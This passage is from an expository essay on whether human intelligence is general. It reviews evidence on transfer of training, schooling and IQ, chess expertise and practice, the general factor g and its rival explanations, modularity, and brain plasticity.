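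Both studies that found a benefit attribute it to mental processes that the trained and tested tasks share. If they are right, the tasks have common elements even though they look different, and whether the transfer counts as "far" depends partly on the definition of "far".

### Does school make people more intelligent?

Training programmes are short. In the 55 studies that Fu and colleagues collected, half of the programmes lasted seven hours or less, compared with about 800 hours in a school year.

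In a 2018 meta-analysis of 42 data sets, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each additional year of schooling raises IQ scores by one to five points, according to *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*. The data covered more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*.

In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024), the size of the gain depends on the kind of study. The largest gain, 5.23 points, comes from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling. An additional year of basic education adds an average of 2.06 points. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a larger gain, 3.7 points per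 year, among more than 100,000 Norwegian men when Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas.

An additional year of higher education is estimated to add 1.20 points, but this is the least reliable of the three figures because it comes from studies that follow people over time and adjust for an earlier test score. Someone who had a bad day at the first test is more able than her score suggests, so she is more likely to go to university and to do well on a later test than others with the same score. The adjustment doesn't fully correct for this, so the estimate counts some of the ability she already had as an effect of university. In *A formal model*, the effect shrinks after accounting for the unreliability of the tests.

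There is strong evidence that basic schooling raises intelligence test scores, because studies can compare people whose schooling differed only because of their birthday or the date of a national reform, which they didn't choose. It is less clear that these gains are far transfer. Schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of sitting tests, all of which help on intelligence tests. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests that school might also improve reasoning and memory, either by giving pupils better strategies or by making heavy demands on those abilities while the brain is developing. We can't tell from higher scores alone which of these has happened.

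Sala and colleagues argue that if years of school have only a modest effect on general ability, a few weeks of training can hardly do more. That is sensible, but the same reasoning limits what their result can show. Suppose school raised IQ by as much as five points a year, and the benefits built up evenly. At that rate, seven hours would add less than 0.003 standard deviations, which no trial of brain training could detect. The null result is therefore good evidence against large gains from brief training, but it leaves largely open what years of varied mental work might do.

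### Would a fixed general ability look any different?

Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant in human cognition". The mind could still have a general ability behind its many skills, even if practice in one skill does not improve unrelated ones.

People could show no far transfer whether they have one general learning ability or a separate one for each skill. Suppose the surgeon who took up chess has a single learning ability that determines how fast she learns anything, and that practice can't change it. Eight years of chess have taught her openings, endgames and common traps, none of which help her sail. A psychologist who tested her sailing before and after those eight years would find no far transfer. If she instead had entirely separate abilities for learning chess and learning to sail, the psychologist would also find no far transfer.

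To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know whether people who learn chess quickly also learn to sail quickly, which is a question for research on the general factor. Sala and colleagues favour something like the first possibility. They argue that people who excel in several fields take in knowledge better and faster than others, so no transfer is needed to explain their success. Their results are therefore compatible both with Yudkowsky's view that different tasks draw on shared mental work and with Armstrong's view that people have a set of specialised parts. But the results count against the schoolmasters' idea of a general ability that grows with exercise like a muscle, or at least one that grows noticeably in a few weeks.

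Transfer studies also provide little evidence about adaptability, because they usually measure how well people do a new task, not how quickly they learn it. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged in 1901 that practice might leave someone no better at a second task but able to improve at it faster. Sala and colleagues used only tests taken immediately after training, so they could easily have missed such an effect.

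However, the absence of far transfer does limit how many skills a person can learn, because each has to be learned separately. If a trade takes 5,000 hours to learn and nothing carries over from one to the next, ten trades take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An engineer might be able to learn any of the jobs involved in building a 747 but not live long enough to learn them all.

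## How narrow is expert skill?

If learning one skill does little to help with the next, people's adaptability depends partly on how broad each skill is. Someone who could handle any chess position after learning the game once would be far more adaptable than someone who had to learn each kind of position separately. Psychologists have studied the breadth of skills mostly in chess players, because tournament ratings measure their skill objectively.

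### Five seconds at a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think. He found that masters considered no more moves and looked no further ahead. Later studies that included much weaker players found that strong players do search more, at least in complicated positions, according to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011). De Groot did find a difference in memory. When he showed players an unfamiliar position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it, masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares, while players below master level did much worse.

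Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They also used boards where the pieces from real games were placed on random squares. The table shows how many pieces each player placed correctly after one five-second look.

| Position | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
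| Endgame (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random squares | Fewer than 4 | Fewer than 4 | Fewer than 4 |

The master's advantage disappeared on random boards, so it can't have come from a better memory in general.

The experiment had only three players, and its master, who was not playing much chess at the time, did worse than de Groot's. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that others came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, the master scored 81%, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of the nine, but he recalled those hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%), so he was not just remembering famous games.

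Later experiments corrected the result for random boards, finding that strong players do keep a small advantage. This may be because random placement sometimes produces familiar patterns, and stronger players know more of them. Players also remember real positions less well when they are mirrored, even though the pieces attack and defend each other exactly as before.

### How chunking works

Chase and Simon explained their results with *chunks*, groups of pieces that a player recognises as a single unit. A castled king with three pawns in front of it might be one. In their account, recall has four steps:

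1. Over years of play and study, a player stores thousands of chunks in long-term memory.
2. When she looks at a board, she recognises some of them and puts a label for each one into short-term memory.
3. Short-term memory has room for about five labels, whether she is a master or a beginner.
4. To rebuild the board, she goes through the labels and retrieves the pieces that each one stands for.

A chess master who remembers five labels can place more than twenty pieces if each label stands for a chunk of four or five, but only five if each stands for a single piece. On a random board, hardly any groups of pieces match a chunk she has stored, so she has to remember single pieces like everyone else.

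Chase and Simon used timing to look for signs of chunks. They filmed players copying a board that stayed in view, and found that pieces placed after the same glance usually followed each other within two seconds. Players working from memory also placed pieces in quick runs separated by longer pauses, as we would expect if they were recalling one chunk at a time.

The details of the theory have changed since 1973. *Chunks in expert memory* concludes that short-term memory holds fewer chunks than Chase and Simon thought, possibly fewer than four, and that masters' chunks are larger. A newer version of the theory adds *templates*, which are large familiar patterns with some squares left open for pieces that vary. Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000. These estimates are rough because researchers inferred them from computer simulations of the memory test.

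Chunks help players choose moves as well as remember positions, because a familiar pattern can bring to mind the kind of move that usually works there. Beginners seem to depend on patterns too. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that found even novices process real positions very differently from random ones.

### A grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening

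Knowing chess patterns does not help with sailing, and it may not help equally in every part of chess. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested this with experts who specialised in different openings, the sequences of moves that begin a game. The players recalled positions and solved problems from openings they played and openings they did not. On their own openings, they did about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill.

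One standard deviation is 200 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. Chassy and Gobet say the loss would make a grandmaster play only like a master when she is away from her usual openings. A player rated 200 points above her opponent can expect to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. So if two players are equally good but only one is familiar with the opening, the other's expected score falls from 50% to about 24%.

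The players also considered fewer moves in familiar openings than in unfamiliar ones, but followed them further ahead. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet doubt that anyone will find general problem-solving strategies worth teaching to future experts.

Some of what an expert knows is even narrower than a chunk. Chassy and Gobet examined 76,562 games from 2008 and noted when a player first left the published opening moves. From this they estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, each useful in exactly one position. The estimate depends on the assumption that the player who left the published moves had known all the earlier ones, which won't always be true, since people sometimes find a standard move themselves.

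But 200 points is a modest loss for a grandmaster. The average rating is 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 who plays like a 2300 keeps four-fifths of her advantage over an average player. Most of her skill carries over from one opening to another, which is substantial near transfer.

Familiar patterns can also hinder experts. Bilalić and colleagues (2008) gave chess players problems that had a well-known solution and a better but less familiar one. The well-known solution stopped many experts from finding the better one, and their performance dropped to that of players rated three standard deviations (600 points) lower. The strongest players were the least affected, so more expertise in the same field seems to reduce this kind of rigidity.

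### Talent and practice

If people become experts by storing patterns, faster learners might become more skilled, or only the hours of practice might matter. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues argued that differences in skill mostly reflect *deliberate practice*, meaning exercises designed to improve particular weaknesses, often with a teacher. The top violin students in their 1993 study had averaged 10,000 hours of practice by age 20, which Malcolm Gladwell later turned into the "10,000-hour rule", as Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* recounts. In 2007, Ericsson and two co-authors went further and claimed that IQ has nothing to do with how well experts such as chess players and doctors perform.

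*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and four mental abilities: reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. This correlation accounts for about 6% of the variance in skill. Someone one standard deviation above average in reasoning (15 points on an IQ scale) should be about 50 Elo points above average at chess, which is a quarter of the advantage of playing a familiar opening.

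Ericsson may be closer to the truth about strong players. Reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.32 in young people but 0.11 in adults, and at 0.32 in unrated players but 0.14 in rated ones. Ericsson thinks this is because skills acquired through practice gradually take over from general ability.

There is also a statistical explanation for the weak correlation. Studies of only strong players cover a narrow range of ratings, and small differences are hard to predict. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes this as a challenge to the whole case against ability. But the effect seems too small here. The rated groups had a standard deviation of 148 rating points instead of the usual 200, and the standard correction for that raises the correlation only from 0.14 to about 0.19.

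A bigger problem is that the adults in these studies all had chess ratings, while most of the young people had none and took a chess test instead. The lower correlation in adults could therefore come from their age, their skill or how researchers measured that skill.

Practice matters less than Ericsson claimed, though more than his critics sometimes suggest. Meta-analyses by Brooke Macnamara and colleagues found that deliberate practice accounts for a sizeable share of the differences in performance, but less than half. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) object that many of the studies behind those results counted hours without assessing whether the practice suited the individual. In their own study of 178 chess players, how well practice predicted skill depended substantially on the quality of the practice.

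*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* supports Ericsson's advice on practice. It followed 44,213 players on Chess.com, who spent more than 90% of their time playing games. An hour of the kind of exercises Ericsson recommended was associated with 3.61 times as much improvement as an hour of play. But the players chose their own training, so those who chose the exercises may have been more determined to improve.

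According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*, every master in a survey of Argentine chess players had practised for at least 3,000 hours, or ten hours a week for nearly six years. Guillermo Campitelli, who ran the survey with Gobet, took up the subject after seeing others practise much less than he did and become much better players. A longitudinal study described in Neuroscience News' *Researchers investigate how important intelligence and practice are in chess* found that both intelligence and practice help people acquire and keep chess skill.

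Starting age matters too. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which 24% of players who had started by age 12 reached international level, compared with 2% of those who started later. Early starters have more years to practise, but two studies found that they end up with higher ratings even after accounting for how much they trained. The surgeon who took up chess at forty-two can beat most of her club, but she is very unlikely to become a grandmaster.

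### Do the best performers specialise early?

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) argue that the very best people mostly did not choose a field young and stick to it, even though that is the obvious strategy if skill is narrow and takes thousands of hours. Their review in *Science* covers 19 datasets on 34,839 top international performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. Its main comparisons, each based on about 5,000 people, are between world-class performers and those just below them.

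- In sport, world-class athletes started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and improved more slowly at first. They had also trained in other sports, on average two of them over nine years.
- In science, Nobel laureates took longer to get their first professorship than winners of national prizes, and had more experience of other disciplines and of work outside science.
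- In chess, the players who ranked in the world's top three over the past decade peaked 48 Elo points above those ranked fourth to tenth, but at the age of 14 they had been 62 points behind them. This comparison involves only 24 players.
- In music, operas by famous composers tended to be more successful if the composer had already written in many genres, and less successful if he had written many operas of the same type.

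World-class and national-class athletes differ by 0.39 to 0.58 standard deviations in early breadth and early progress. The difference for practice in other sports is 0.51, which means that a randomly chosen world-class athlete would have done more of it than a randomly chosen national-class athlete about 64% of the time.

The pattern is reversed among children, where the best young athletes specialise early and improve fast. Most of them don't later reach the top, and in chess, nearly 90% of the names differ between the world's ten best players under 14 and the ten best adults. Early success is still a very good sign, since athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as others to reach senior ones. But more than 99% of young athletes never compete at that level, so most senior stars come from this much larger group.

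Güllich and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between early variety and later success:

- **Search and match.** People who try several fields are more likely to find the one that suits them best.
- **Enhanced learning capital.** Varied practice makes people more flexible thinkers and better learners.
- **Limited risks.** People who specialise later are less likely to suffer injuries, burn out or get stuck in a field they no longer enjoy.

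Only enhanced learning capital involves transfer. A boy who tries the violin, football and chess and discovers a gift for chess has gained a lot from the violin lessons, even if they did nothing for his chess.

### Why a correlation among elites can mislead

The link may not be causal. In the general population, tall people jump no higher than short people, but *Jumping to Conclusions* points out that within an elite volleyball team, the shorter players tend to be the better jumpers. A short person gets into such a team only by jumping exceptionally well, so the pattern comes from selection and doesn't show that being short helps people jump.

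Something similar could make a slow start look like an advantage. Suppose we follow 100 chess prodigies and 100 slower starters from the age of 14, with these results:

| | Could become world-class | Could become national-class | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prodigies | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 slower starters | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The prodigies are twice as likely to become world-class. They also have sponsors, so all of them who are good enough keep playing. Slower starters have no sponsors, and most who aren't heading for the very top quit and get a job, so only five of the 30 potential national-class players continue. A researcher who later studies elite adults will find that 10 of the 15 slower starters (67%) are world-class, but only 20 of the 60 prodigies (33%). If the slower starters also played several sports as children, that will appear to explain their success.

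Michel Nivard, whose criticism appears in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), calls the negative link between early and peak performance "the mechanical consequence of selection". That is too strong, because the reversal depends on who drops out. If all 30 potential national-class players had carried on, the prodigies would still have come out ahead, by 33% to 25%. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and the records of chess players and athletes to show that selection alone can reverse a predictor, but that the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researchers define "elite".

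Güllich and colleagues considered two statistical artefacts, the small differences among top performers and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme over time, and argued that neither would explain a negative link. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't address selective dropout. Differences in talent could also make the link misleading, since a gifted teenager may have more time for other activities, such as playing the flute.

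Testing whether early variety causes later success would require assigning children to it at random and following them for thirty years. In the much shorter randomised and controlled trials that Sala and colleagues reviewed, far transfer was close to zero. The elite data are a reason to keep looking for transfer over many years of varied practice, but they don't establish it. *What Makes a Champion?*, an earlier meta-analysis of 6,096 athletes, found that coached practice in other sports predicted world-class performance, but informal games organised by the children themselves barely predicted it. Any explanation of the elite data has to account for that difference.

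### What can one person become expert in?

Research on expertise is mainly relevant to adaptability, and it shows that what people learn is much narrower than their ability to learn. People can learn tens of thousands of chess patterns, none of them innate, and experts in other fields also remember meaningful material from their own field better than novices do. People seem to use much the same method of learning to build very different skills.

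Expert skill builds slowly. To acquire 100,000 chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces, in ten years, a chess player would have to learn about 27 every day. Those chunks are useless for surgery, so learning a second field takes years more, even for talented people. Most experts have only one field, or perhaps two.

We can't tell from this evidence whether there are fields that people can't master at all. Psychologists recruit experts from fields that already have them, so their data leave out skills that no one can learn, such as identifying a person's smoking habits from a photograph of the retina.

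## Does one general ability lie behind human performance, or many separate ones?

If a single learning ability lies behind every skill, people who learn chess quickly should also tend to learn sailing quickly. Psychologists have compared people's school marks and test scores for more than a century, and they have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, whichever tests we choose. They agree that this pattern, called the *positive manifold*, exists, but they disagree about what causes it.

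### Spearman's fifteen correlations

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared preparatory school pupils' rankings in four subjects, in music, and in telling apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. A correlation of 1 would mean two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
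| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, even the one between French and hearing small differences in pitch. They also shrink fairly steadily towards the right and the bottom of the table. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and argued that we should expect it if every subject depends, to varying degrees, on one shared ability and also on something specific to that subject.

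If he was right, each subject has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the shared ability, and the correlation between any two subjects is the product of their loadings. That lets us work out the loading for music:

1. Multiply music's correlations with classics and French: 0.63 × 0.57 = 0.36.
2. Divide by the correlation between classics and French: 0.36 / 0.83 = 0.43. The loadings of classics and French cancel out, which leaves the square of music's loading.
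3. Take the square root, which is 0.66.

Using English and maths in place of classics and French gives 0.64. The two answers nearly agree, as they should if there is only one shared ability. The last column of the table gives the loadings that best fit all fifteen correlations. The product of any two loadings is within 0.06 of the corresponding correlation.

Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the differences between pupils in that subject that the general factor, *g*, accounts for. That share is 92% for classics, 42% for music and 63% on average. In modern sets of intelligence tests, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*), so around half of it has nothing to do with *g*. But *g* hardly depends on which tests a psychologist picks. *The Rise and Fall of G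 in AGI* cites research in which the general factors from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

Spearman concluded more than his data supported. After adjusting for measurement error, he compared what the school subjects had in common with what music and pitch had in common. One formula gave a correlation of 1.04, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1, and another gave 0.96. He averaged them to get 1.00 and concluded that the two were the same.

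He did notice that similar subjects share something extra. John Carroll's *Human cognitive abilities* (1993) reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged the results in three layers, with *g* at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and many narrow skills at the bottom. *Three-Stratum Theory* (Davis and Francis, 2020) lists the broad abilities as fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (using what one has learned), memory, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval and two kinds of speed. This middle layer is the least secure. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of the same data and found that Carroll had probably identified too many broad abilities, and that almost none of them added much to what *g* already explained.

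### Four explanations of the same correlations

**A common cause.** Spearman thought the common cause was a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Later candidates include the speed of the brain, working memory, control of attention, and the mitochondria that supply cells with energy. If any of these is right, one property of the brain should raise or lower performance on everything. Psychologists have looked for a century without agreeing on one. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) consider this the main weakness of the explanation. They suggest that *g* might instead be like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing it.

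**Sampling.** Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced Spearman's pattern with dice. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and added up different selections of the dice to make ten "test scores". Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five of the ten, so there was no general factor. For example, two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five dice in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. The scores still passed Spearman's statistical check for a general factor.

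Thomson chose his selections of dice carefully, but random selections work too. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, independent processes, and one test draws on a random 600 of them and another on a random 500. The tests will share about 300 processes, so their correlation will be about 300/√(600 × 500), or 0.55. That equals √0.6 × √0.5, a product of two loadings, as in Spearman's theory. But a high loading requires a very large sample. Music would have to draw on 42% of the mind's processes, and classics on 92%.

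The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings, which is hard to explain on this account. They also pointed out that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas losing processes that many tests share should impair abilities generally. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that all the findings behind these objections are robust.

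**Mutual reinforcement.** In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) compare the mind to a lake. If clean water, plants and fish all help each other, a lake that does well on one measure will do well on the others, with no "lake factor" behind them. Abilities might help each other in the same way while a child grows up. A bigger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. In their model, each ability grows at this rate:

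dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, such as vocabulary.
- aᵢ is how fast it grows.
- Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help from other abilities.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability (xᵢ) ends up at its own limit (Kᵢ) plus the help it gets from all the others (Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ). One simulation of the model covered 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. The limits were chosen independently, so someone with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for vocabulary. When the abilities gave each other no help (M = 0), they did not correlate. With M at 0.05, they correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the scores well. At that setting, help from the other fifteen abilities raised a typical ability from its limit of 3 to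 12 (3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12).

This is compatible with the evidence that practice in one skill hardly improves others, because with M at 0.05, anything that permanently raises one ability raises each of the others by only a sixth as much. In the trials with active controls that Sala and colleagues reviewed, working-memory training improved other memory tasks by 0.24 standard deviations. The model would therefore predict a gain of about 0.04 on unrelated tasks, and the average they found for far transfer was 0.03. Effects this small are enough for the model to work, and brain-training trials can't rule them out.

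Under the model, early test scores should also be poor predictors of later ones. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18. However, the psychologist Gilles Gignac argues that *g* is stable from age three, when it should still be forming if mutual reinforcement creates it. Van der Maas and a colleague dispute his premise.

**Process overlap.** In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a newer version of sampling that names the kinds of process involved. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Most tests need some executive processes, so scores correlate, but no single process is necessary for every question. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway therefore explain the correlations without a general ability.

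Strength in one of these processes can't fully make up for weakness in another, whereas Thomson's dice just add up. Suppose a puzzle needs both executive and spatial processes, and someone has a 50% chance of managing the executive part and a 90% chance of managing the spatial part. She will solve it 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9), and even perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50%. Weak executive processes therefore hold people back on many tests. This fits the strong link between working memory and *g*, but Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not yet specify what the executive processes are.

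| Explanation | What *g* is | What we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A real property of each brain | One measurable property that affects every test |
| Sampling | A result of tests sharing processes | No correlation between tests that share no processes |
| Mutual reinforcement | A result of abilities helping each other grow | Correlations that strengthen during childhood |
| Process overlap | A result of many tests needing executive processes | The highest loadings on tests that make heavy executive demands |

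Test scores alone can't answer this question. According to *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they describe the brain very differently. The simplest mutual-reinforcement model also implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. More than one explanation may be true, since people whose brains work faster might also benefit more from abilities that reinforce each other.

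### What differences between people can't tell us

Even if psychologists agreed on the cause of *g*, it would explain why some people do better than others, not how anyone's mind works. The pocket calculators in the earlier example had a strong general factor but couldn't learn anything. Conversely, if everyone had the same superb all-purpose reasoning ability and differed only in eyesight, hearing and steadiness of hand, and these were uncorrelated, tests would find no general factor even though every mind was very general.

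Van der Maas and colleagues warned in 2017 against concluding from *g* that the brain has a single module for general intelligence. They drew a comparison with chess, where practice explains many of the differences between players, but we learn almost nothing from this about how people play. To find out how a mind is built, we need other evidence, such as which problems people find easy, what infants already know and which abilities an injury can destroy.

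### Modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that part of the mind consists of *modules*. A module handles one kind of information, works fast and automatically, and can't use what the rest of the mind knows. For example, in the Müller-Lyer visual illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. They still look unequal after you have measured them and know they are equal.

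Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that deciding what to believe was not. A detective may need to combine chemistry, train timetables and gossip, so her reasoning can't be limited to one kind of information.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby extended the idea to reasoning. In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) argued that natural selection should have produced special procedures for important problems that our ancestors faced repeatedly. One such problem is trading favours, which only works if people can spot those who don't return them. If people have a procedure for this, they should reason better about cheating than about other subjects, even when the logic is the same.

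### Cards, beer and cassava

Cosmides tested this with a puzzle Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, B, 2 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to check that every card with an A has a 2 on the other side?

The answer is A and 5, because only an A paired with some other number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 2, or just A. Five of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) reports that more than 80% of people usually fail.

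Now suppose the cards describe four people in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking Coke, one is 24 and one is 16. Who do you need to check to make sure all the beer drinkers are over 18? More than half of people correctly choose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the two puzzles have the same logical form.

People might do better because they know about drinking ages, so Cosmides invented a rule for an imaginary tribe: a man who eats cassava root, an aphrodisiac, must have a tattoo on his face. Most people correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo. In other versions she reversed the rule, so that any man with a tattoo must eat cassava. The correct choice was now the other two men, but most people still picked the possible cheaters. She concluded that they were not using general logic.

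Dan Sperber and Vittorio Girotto think the puzzle tests how people understand the question, not how they reason. In one of their examples, a prince who believes in free markets boasts that everyone of working age in his country has a job. Readers naturally take this as a denial that anyone is unemployed, and 70% correctly chose to check the person of working age and the person without a job, even though nobody in the story was cheating. When the prince said instead that everyone over 65 was *without* a job, only 25% chose correctly.

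In another experiment, Girotto, Sperber and colleagues asked people to check whether travellers had followed a rule requiring a cholera vaccination for East Africa. When the rule was in force, 62% chose the logically correct cards. When it had lapsed and people had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose those cards, and 71% checked the travellers who might have obeyed it.

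Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick replied that a specialised procedure should override general comprehension whenever both apply. They may be right, but then we can't use the puzzle to tell which account is correct, because both predict that people will answer well when it involves cheating.

The results also can't show that the procedure is innate. Cosmides says her experiments did not test where it comes from, and the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already suggested that people learn general rules about permission from experience. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that even language models, which have no evolutionary history of trading favours, reason differently depending on the subject.

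In 2002, Valerie Stone and colleagues reported somewhat better evidence for a separate procedure, though from only one patient, a man known as R.M. After brain damage, he did much worse on rules about cheating than on safety rules of the same logical form, although healthy people find the two kinds about equally easy.

### What infants know and what injuries destroy

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, argues that infants start with *core knowledge* of a few subjects, including objects, numbers, places and the actions of other people. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards like a drawbridge, gradually hiding a box behind it. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box should have been than when it stopped at the box, which suggests they expected the hidden box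 to still be there. In a later study by Fei Xu and Spelke, six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12.

These experiments are hard to interpret because a longer look shows that an infant noticed a difference, but not why. Infants can also learn a good deal about objects in five months. But if infants have core knowledge, it makes later learning easier and does not obviously limit it, since children who can't tell 8 dots from 12 go on to learn arithmetic.

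Brain injuries give clearer evidence that adult minds have specialised parts. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise objects. A patient known as C.K. had the opposite problem, so the first group's difficulty can't be just that faces are harder to recognise. Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe language impairments who could no longer understand many sentences but could still solve arithmetic problems, including ones with brackets.

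A brain injury can remove a single ability even if no part of the brain evolved specifically for it. For example, a stroke in a small area towards the back of the left side of the brain can leave someone unable to read, although they can still see, speak and even write. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people never learned it, so this area's specialisation for reading must come from learning rather than natural selection.

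### Can one part of the brain learn another's job?

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has separate areas for sight, hearing and touch. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested how fixed these areas are by operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the relay station that normally carries signals from the ear to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, though their layout was less orderly.

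In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported that ferrets could use this rewired cortex to see. They had rewired only one side of each animal's brain. They trained the ferrets through the normal side to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. They then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, and the ferrets went to the spout for light. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets no longer responded to that light.

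The visual cortex therefore seems to be visual largely because of the input it receives. But the ferrets saw less sharply than normal, and the researchers had to operate on them at birth. The fibres from the eye also kept much of their spatial order, so the experiment doesn't test LeCun's prediction that a child with a scrambled optic nerve would never learn to see properly. Human brains show similar flexibility. When people who have been blind since early childhood read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active, and they make more mistakes if magnetic pulses disrupt it.

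The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading *recycles* visual cortex that evolved for other uses. In 2010 he and his colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The better someone read, the more strongly written words activated the area where a stroke can impair reading. In good readers, the same area also responded somewhat less to faces. Learning to read had changed what this area did, whether people learned in childhood or adulthood.

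The brain area that recognises written words is in nearly the same place in readers of English, Chinese and Hebrew, which suggests that some parts of the cortex are better suited to reading than others. Dehaene argues that this area was already good at recognising small shapes and well connected to the language areas. Adults can therefore develop new specialised parts, but probably only by adapting older ones that suit the new task.

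### A network for hard problems

Some parts of the brain don't seem to specialise in any subject. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calls certain areas in the frontal and parietal lobes the *multiple-demand network* because they become more active when almost any task gets harder. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing easy and hard versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations, and found that the same areas were more active during the hard version of most tasks.

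The network also seems to matter for performance on intelligence tests. Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues found in 2010 that among 80 people with brain damage, those who had lost more of this network had lost more fluid intelligence, while the amount of damage elsewhere made little difference. In a later study by the same group, damage to the language areas reduced people's fluency with words but not their fluid intelligence.

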